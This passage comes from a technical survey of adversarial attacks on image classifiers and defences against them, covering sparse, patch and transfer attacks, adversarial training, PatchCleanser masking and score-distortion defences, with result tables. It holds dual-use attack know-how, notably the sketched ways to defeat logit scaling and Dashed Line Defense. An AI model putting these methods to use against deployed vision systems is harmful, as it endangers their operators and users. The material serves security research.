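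It's also hard to tell which frequencies are responsible for the transfer. With the ImageNet settings, the frame uses only two wave frequencies along each axis, zero and the highest that a pixel grid can represent. The windows are as wide as the image, so the patterns are broad bumps, some smooth and some alternating from one pixel to the next. Combined, they can still produce any perturbation. The results suggest that the shape of the permitted set affects transfer, but they don't show that models share a weakness to any particular frequency band.

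### Sparse changes

Attacks that change only some of the pixels seem to transfer poorly. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and tested perturbations on five other convolutional networks and five transformers. The attacks aimed to change about 10% of the pixels, with a limit of 10/255 on each colour value:

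| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 100% | 18.8% | 6.8% |
| sPGD, best version | nearly 100% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| TSAA | 75.4% | 25.2% | 7.5% |
| GPG | 80.7% | 33.0% | 9.1% |
| TSAA with density control | 84.6% | 40.8% | 12.7% |
| GPG with density control | 83.1% | 42.1% | 13.4% |

PGD₀ and sPGD fit each perturbation to the surrogate one image at a time, and the perturbations overfit it. TSAA and GPG train a generator, a network that learns from many images how to produce a perturbation for a new one. Their perturbations fool the surrogate less often than those from PGD₀ and sPGD, but fool other models more often.

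Song and Jung contributed a way to control perturbation density, or how many pixels the generator changes. Training normally includes a fixed penalty for changing pixels, which makes the final number hard to predict. They raise the penalty after each round of training if the generator changes too many pixels and lower it if it changes too few. This gave better control and also improved transfer, though not on every target. GPG's success rate fell from 18.4% to 13.5% on Inception v3 but rose from 54.7% to 73.8% on a wider version of ResNet-50. Both rates were higher on the wider ResNet-50, evidently because similar networks share more weaknesses.

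The number of changed pixels seems to matter. In one training run, the share of pixels the generator changed first fell to around 4% or 5%, then rose to 9.9%. During that rise, the average success rate on the ten unseen models increased from 17.1% to 27.1%. The generator had also trained for longer by then, so the number of changed pixels may not explain the whole increase.

Transfer also depends on which pixels are changed, so an attacker can't improve it simply by altering more of them. At the same stage of training, the ordinary GPG generator changed 15.3% of the pixels but succeeded only 23.2% of the time. Adding changes at random positions made the density-controlled generators less successful.

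The density figures are averages, so a generator can change more pixels on difficult images, as it can under STROKE's average area limit. This can reverse the ranking. When Song and Jung counted any image with more than 10% of its pixels changed as a failure, GPG's average over all ten models fell to 8.0% and TSAA's to 6.4%, below PGD₀'s 12.8%. With density control, TSAA reached 15.7%.

Even 10% of a 224 × 224 image is about 5,000 pixels, a hundred times as many as a typical few-pixel attack changes. If changing fewer pixels worsens transfer, a 50-pixel attack should transfer very badly, but the experiment can't settle this because its changes were faint and few-pixel attacks use full-strength colours.

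Comparing these rates directly with those for whole-image attacks in the benchmark would also be unfair, because the whole-image perturbations are much larger. Changing 10% of the pixels by 10/255 gives an L2 norm of about 4.8, while changing every pixel by 16/255 gives about 24.3. Sparse attacks might compare better under equal L2 limits.

### Patches

There is less evidence on patches, and most of it concerns a very hard task. The universal patches that Croce and colleagues made from one network's gradients almost never worked on another network, but they had to make it predict one particular class on new images and at random positions. A patch that only needed to cause some mistake on one image might transfer much better.

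PatchAttack suggests more promising transfer, since its VGG-19 textures also worked against other architectures, perhaps because different models recognise similar textures. However, this isn't strictly transfer, because the attack still queried each target to choose a texture and its position.

### What survives equal testing

The benchmark gives some reason for caution about published improvements in transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones, which they attribute to unfair comparisons in earlier papers. VMI-FGSM, which steadies each step by sampling gradients near the current image, averaged 52.7% over the benchmark's 13 models. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it had a lower average. AI-FGTM, for example, averaged 36.3%, below the 38.3% of the simpler MI-FGSM.

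Some of those methods could still be useful combined with others, which the benchmark didn't test. The benchmark's overall averages include the surrogate and five defences. On an adversarially trained model, even the weakest attacks appear to succeed about 40% of the time, probably because the benchmark counts images that the model gets wrong even without an attack. The averages over unseen, undefended models are therefore a better guide to transfer between ordinary classifiers.

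Many gains hold up, including the large one from spectrum simulation. OPS, which combines many image transformations with random perturbations, has the highest success rate among the input-varying attacks, averaging 96.5% on the seven unseen models. Even targeted attacks can transfer between ordinary models. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine, made the unseen models predict the chosen class 77.6% of the time on average, using 300 steps and no frequency restriction.

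These results all allow changes of up to 16/255. The GreedyPixel paper used a limit of 4/255, and the three pure transfer attacks it tested fooled ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer on only about 4% to 20% of images, far below the success rates of GreedyPixel, which queries the target. DeCoWA, one of the three, fooled one target on only 8.0% of images in that paper, but its success rate was at least 59.8% on every unseen undefended model in the benchmark.

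The two papers used different surrogates, so the limit may not account for the entire gap. But the limit does matter, because AutoAttack improved from 33.6% to 44.0% with the same models when its limit doubled. To have a good chance of success, an attacker who can't query the target may need a considerably stronger perturbation, which people are more likely to notice.

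## How defended models change the comparison

Defenders usually prepare for one kind of perturbation, so two attacks with similar success rates on an undefended model can have very different rates on a defended one. Wang and colleagues tested GreedyPixel, limited to changes of at most 4/255, and BruSLeAttack, which could change ten pixels to any colour. Both succeeded on almost every image against an undefended CIFAR-10 network. On three defended models, GreedyPixel's success rate fell to 14–21%, while BruSLeAttack's fell only to 57–76%.

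### Adversarial training and its limits

All three models had been through adversarial training. At each step of this training, the defender attacks the training images and then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the attacked images correctly. In symbols, the defender looks for the weights that minimise

**average over training images of (the largest loss that any *δ* in *T* can cause)**

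where *T* is again the set of permitted perturbations, except that this time the defender chooses it. For most published models, *T* contains every change within a small L-infinity limit, often 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The training gives the model no direct reason to resist anything outside *T*.

A linear model shows why protection against faint changes needn't extend to strong ones. Suppose the margin is 1.0, and each change to a colour value shifts the margin by the size of the change times that value's weight. If the absolute values of the weights for all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image add up to 20, an attacker who changes every colour value by 8/255 can lower the margin by at most 0.63, so the image is still classified correctly.

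Ten pixels contain 30 colour values. If the weights add up to 20 and are all equal, changing these 30 values by the full range lowers the margin by at most 0.20. If the weights still add up to 20 but the 30 largest are 0.1 each, the same attack can lower the margin by up to 3.0, even though the image is exactly as safe from faint changes. Training against an L-infinity limit restrains the sum of the weights, but a few-pixel attack depends on the largest ones.

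Wang and colleagues report these success rates on the three models, with up to 20,000 queries for the black-box attacks that use them:

| Attack | Limit | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-82-8 | XCiT-S12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (white-box) | 4/255 | 16.7% | 14.2% | 21.8% |
| GreedyPixel | 4/255 | 16.4% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| MCG | 4/255 | 15.3% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| SQBA | 4/255 | 10.3% | 9.3% | 15.1% |
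| DeCoWA | 4/255 | 9.9% | 9.0% | 13.4% |
| BruSLeAttack | 10 pixels | 72.5% | 75.5% | 57.1% |
| GreedyPixel | none | 84.6% | 82.7% | 93.2% |

GreedyPixel comes within half a percentage point of AutoAttack, which uses the models' gradients, so its low success rates at 4/255 probably reflect the models' robustness rather than a poor search. Even these rates may be too high, because Wang and colleagues divide successes by all attacked images and don't mention excluding images the model already misclassified. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models typically misclassify 5% to 10% of ordinary images, which could account for most of DeCoWA's apparent successes.

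The last row isn't a few-pixel result, because the attacks in these tests kept going after their first success, and 20,000 queries are enough for GreedyPixel to try every pixel in the image twice. An attacker who may recolour every pixel could replace the image with a different one, so the remaining failures must come from the greedy search.

XCiT-S12, a transformer, was the easiest of the three models to fool with faint changes and the hardest to fool by changing ten pixels. The ten-pixel result fits Vo and colleagues' finding that a transformer resisted few-pixel attacks better than a convolutional network did.

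Despite its advantage, BruSLeAttack is easier to detect. Wang and colleagues also tested a detector, a separate program that flags suspicious images, and set it to flag 5% of clean ones. It flagged 81.9% of BruSLeAttack's images, 31.5% of those from GreedyPixel without a limit, and only 8% to 11% of those from attacks limited to 4/255. The detector's training had included patch attacks, so it may have been particularly good at spotting strong local changes. An attacker facing both an adversarially trained model and a detector would have trouble with either kind of perturbation.

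DiffPure, the purification defence that Wang and colleagues tested, adds noise to each incoming image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. It held BruSLeAttack's success rate to 30.8%, far better than adversarial training did, but GreedyPixel at 4/255 still succeeded on 23.4% of images. Some of these errors come from the defence itself. DeCoWA's success rate was 8.7% without purification and 16.2% with it, which Wang and colleagues attribute to distortion of the images.

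Frequency attacks within the same L-infinity limit have no such gap to exploit. *T* contains both coarse and fine patterns, so the training covers both, at least in principle. Coarse patterns did transfer better than unrestricted ones to the defended ImageNet models of 2019, but those attacks used a limit of 16/255 and were mostly against defences that filtered out fine detail.

### Training on few-pixel changes

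A defender worried about few-pixel attacks can include them in *T*. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes two networks, sAT and sTRADES, that were trained on images in which an attack called sPGD had changed up to 120 pixels. Each is named after the variant of training it used. sPGD is a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients to decide which pixels to change and how.

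The paper compares them with other CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model still gets right after the attack:

| Model | Pixels allowed | sPGD, better version | Sparse-RS | GRS | All attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, L-infinity training | 20 | 8.7% | 5.8% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| XCiT-S12, L-infinity training | 20 | 9.7% | 16.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
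| sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 58.0% | 56.3% |

The two models in the middle are apparently two that Wang and colleagues also attacked. With 20 pixels, Sparse-RS reduced their accuracy to 6% and 16%. L-infinity training seems to help a little, since ten pixels broke the standard network almost completely. Training on sparse changes helps far more. Under Sparse-RS, which needs only scores, sAT still classified 35% of images correctly and sTRADES 61%.

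On ImageNet, L-infinity adversarial training helped some models much more than others. Under a 50-pixel Sparse-RS attack, a standard ResNet-50 classified 5.3% of images correctly, compared with 6.5% to 9.5% for three adversarially trained convolutional networks and 40.3% for an adversarially trained XCiT. These percentages include images that the models misclassified before the attack, so they don't show exactly how many correct predictions the attack changed.

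Testing with sPGD alone can make a defended model look much more robust than it is. In the sPGD column, sAT withstands 20-pixel attacks on 75% of images, but it withstands all the attacks together on less than 32%. sAT was trained against sPGD, and its gradients are now a poor guide for that attack. On sAT and sTRADES, *Propose with the Gradient* found a negative correlation between the gradient's ranking of pixels and their true effect, so the pixels ranked as most useful tended to help the attack least.

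Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients don't affect it. It keeps a swap only if the loss falls. In the paper's example, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful to change, the attacker may change 20, and the attack succeeds once those 20 include ten helpful ones. An attack that randomly swaps one pixel at a time, and keeps each swap that improves the set, needs about 300 steps on average. One that follows an uninformative gradient and accepts every step has at most about a 1 in 70 million chance of succeeding at any given step.

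Ignoring gradients wastes queries when the gradients are informative. On the ImageNet XCiT model with a budget of 100 pixels, Sparse-RS left 34.0% of images unbroken, while the better of the two sPGD versions left 15.8%. The usual evaluation therefore runs both versions of sPGD as well as Sparse-RS and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds.

The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), combines the two approaches in a single run. It uses the gradient to propose pixel swaps and the loss to decide whether to accept them. It follows the gradient's ranking more closely when choosing pixels to drop than when choosing pixels to add. It avoids proposing the same pixel again until it has accepted a move, because the gradient and the ranking stay the same until then.

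Checking the loss was the most important part of GRS. When the attack skipped this check and accepted every proposed swap, robust accuracy on sTRADES rose from 58.0% to 87.2%, which would have made the model look much safer than it is. The full attack came within one percentage point of the three-attack evaluation, or beat it, on 17 of the 18 main settings, with less than half of the maximum computation.

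GRS needs gradients, so defenders can use it but black-box attackers can't. GRS alone missed some weaknesses in sAT, where adding the older attacks lowered robust accuracy by another three points. Any robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper limit that a stronger search may lower.

### Masking out a patch

Adversarial training on small image-wide changes leaves models vulnerable to patches, much as it does to single-pixel changes. In 2020, Yang and colleagues reported that PatchAttack, which chooses the position of its patches, also got past leading defences of the time. Training on patches is more promising. Rao, Stutz and Schiele, who devised LOAP, reported in the same year that this training made CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models considerably more robust to patches with optimised locations.

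Patches also allow a kind of defence that comes with a guarantee. A patch has to fit into one region, so a defender who covers that region removes the whole attack. The difficulty is that the defender doesn't know where the patch is. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2021, solves this with two rounds of masking:

1. Cover one part of the image with a mask and classify the result. Repeat this for every mask in a fixed set, arranged so that at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever it is.
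2. If all the predictions agree, return that class.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority. Leave it in place, add every mask in the set as a second one, and classify again. If all of these predictions match the one from the first mask, return that class.
4. If no minority prediction passes this test, return the majority's.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a cat as a toaster. Most masks leave the patch visible, so most predictions are "toaster", but the mask that hides it gives "cat". In the second round the patch stays hidden, so every prediction is "cat" and the defence returns "cat". If some other mask leaves the patch visible and gives "fox", a second-round mask hides the patch and gives "cat", so "fox" fails the test.

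PatchCleanser works against any patch of the permitted size if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The defender can check this on a labelled image without running an attack. With 36 masks, the check takes 666 predictions (36 with one mask and 630 with two). On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. For that 62.1% of images, no patch of that size can change the prediction, whatever its content or position, even if the attacker has the model's weights. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%.

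A 2% patch on a 224 × 224 image is about 32 pixels wide, so the guarantee covers the 20 × 20 patches from the main Patch-RS tests but not the 40 × 40 ones from the targeted tests, which would need larger masks. It also doesn't cover 50 scattered pixels, although their total area is only a twentieth of the 2% patch's, because no single mask hides them all. The same is true of frames, STROKE's scattered lines and the distributed patch of He and colleagues. Confining a patch attack to one region makes it less successful on an ordinary model, and also makes it possible for this defense to rule the attack out.

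PatchCleanser is slow because it makes many extra predictions. PatchCURE (Xiang et al., 2023) can be tuned to trade robustness for speed, with settings ranging from the robustness of the best earlier certified defences to roughly the speed of an undefended model. Certified defences against few-pixel changes also exist, but they can't work by hiding a single region.

### Distorting the scores

Score-based attacks need to know whether the last change helped, and a defender can make that harder without retraining the model. The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all of the model's raw scores, called logits, by a new random number for each query. The highest score stays the highest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. For two classes *i* and *j*, with probabilities *p* before scaling by *m* and *p′* after it,

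**p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^m**

Suppose a two-class model gives "cat" 0.80 and "dog" 0.20, a ratio of 4 and a margin of 0.60. With *m* = 0.5, the ratio falls to 2 and the margin to 0.33. With *m* = 2, they rise to 16 and 0.88. These swings are far larger than the effect of most single attack steps, so the attacker keeps some changes that hurt the attack and rejects some that help it.

The paper tested the defence on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with up to 10,000 queries. The table compares it with an older defence that adds random noise to the input. Square Attack had an L-infinity limit of 0.05, and BruSLeAttack could change 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet:

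| Defence | Square, CIFAR-10 | BruSLeAttack, CIFAR-10 | Square, ImageNet | BruSLeAttack, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise | 79.0% | 96.9% | 75.5% | 71.0% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.1% | 54.1% | 48.5% | 37.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the few-pixel attack holds up better under both defences. Input noise barely affects it, perhaps because recolouring one of only 1,024 pixels shifts the scores by more than the noise does. On ImageNet, Square Attack does slightly better instead, so these results don't favour either kind of perturbation. (The ImageNet test of BruSLeAttack used only 200 images.)

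The size of the permitted change matters more. Letting BruSLeAttack change 300 pixels instead of 100 raised its success on the defended ResNet-50 from 37.3% to 60.8%, and doubling Square Attack's limit raised its success from 48.5% to 86.9%. An attack that starts with a large change can fool the model before it needs any feedback. When Square Attack succeeded at the smaller limit, it needed only 14 queries on average.

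An attacker can also try to undo the distortion by averaging several of the model's outputs for each candidate. In another CIFAR-10 test, under the widest scaling, Square Attack succeeded on 36.3% of images without averaging, 42.5% when it averaged ten outputs per candidate, and 73.2% when it averaged a hundred.

There may be a much more efficient attack. The paper assumes that the attacker receives the scaled logits, and scaling doesn't change their proportions. If the logits are 6, 4 and 1, the gap between the top two is 0.4 times the gap between the first and the last. Multiplying them by 3 gives 18, 12 and 3, and the ratio is still 0.4. An attacker who minimised a ratio of this kind instead of the margin should get the same value whatever the random multiplier was. The tests didn't include such an attack. The attack would be harder against a service that returned only rounded probabilities,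 since large multipliers push the top probability so close to 1 that rounding hides the rest.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, distort the margin by a fixed rule instead of a random one. They developed this defence after finding a way around AAA, an earlier defence that makes the margin appear to rise in places where it is falling. If an attack on AAA stops making progress, it can start accepting changes that raise the apparent margin, then switch back when it gets stuck again. *Random Logit Scaling* describes the same method, which raised Square Attack's success against one version of AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%.

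The new rule divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length *τ*. If *b* is the start of the interval and *r* is how far the true margin lies above it, the model returns one of two values:

**upper value = b + hτ + (1 − h) × r**

**lower value = b + hτ − h × r**

The choice between them alternates over very narrow bands of *r*. With Fu and colleagues' settings, *τ* = 6 and *h* = 0.3, a true margin of 4.0 appears as 0.60, 3.9 appears as 4.53, and 3.8 appears as 0.66. An attacker at 4.0 would reject both lower margins because they look worse. Always accepting increases in the apparent margin doesn't work either, because it can rise or fall as the true margin falls.

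Fu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images with Square Attack, using 2,500 queries and four different rules for accepting changes. The table shows the accuracy that remained under the rule that worked best against each defence:

| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| AAA, linear version | 22.2% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
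| AAA, sine version | 36.8% | 41.5% | 56.3% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 60.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |

The best rule against Dashed Line Defense was simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum. But this rule is generally weak, leaving WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy undefended and 60.9% with the defence. A better adaptive attack might therefore reduce the defended model's accuracy considerably more.

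The protection seems to depend on keeping *τ* and *h* secret, because an attacker who knows both can recover *r* from the apparent margin. Within an interval, the lower values all lie below *b* + *hτ* and the upper values above it, except at a single point where they meet. The attacker can therefore tell which formula the model used and solve it for *r*. For example, an apparent margin of 0.60 must be a lower value, and (1.8 − 0.60) / 0.3 gives the true value of 4.0.

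Fu and colleagues used only Square Attack, and neither paper tested patches or cosine patterns. Sparse-RS, Patch-RS and SimBA also compare scores to choose which changes to keep, so false scores should mislead them too. The size of the effect probably depends on how strong a change each attack can make at the start.

Neither defence changes the predicted class, so label-only attacks, including Zhou and colleagues' few-pixel method, work as before. That method rarely reached a chosen class under a tight limit, so these defences protect more against targeted few-pixel attacks than against untargeted ones. Transfer attacks don't use the target model's scores, so distorting the scores doesn't affect them.
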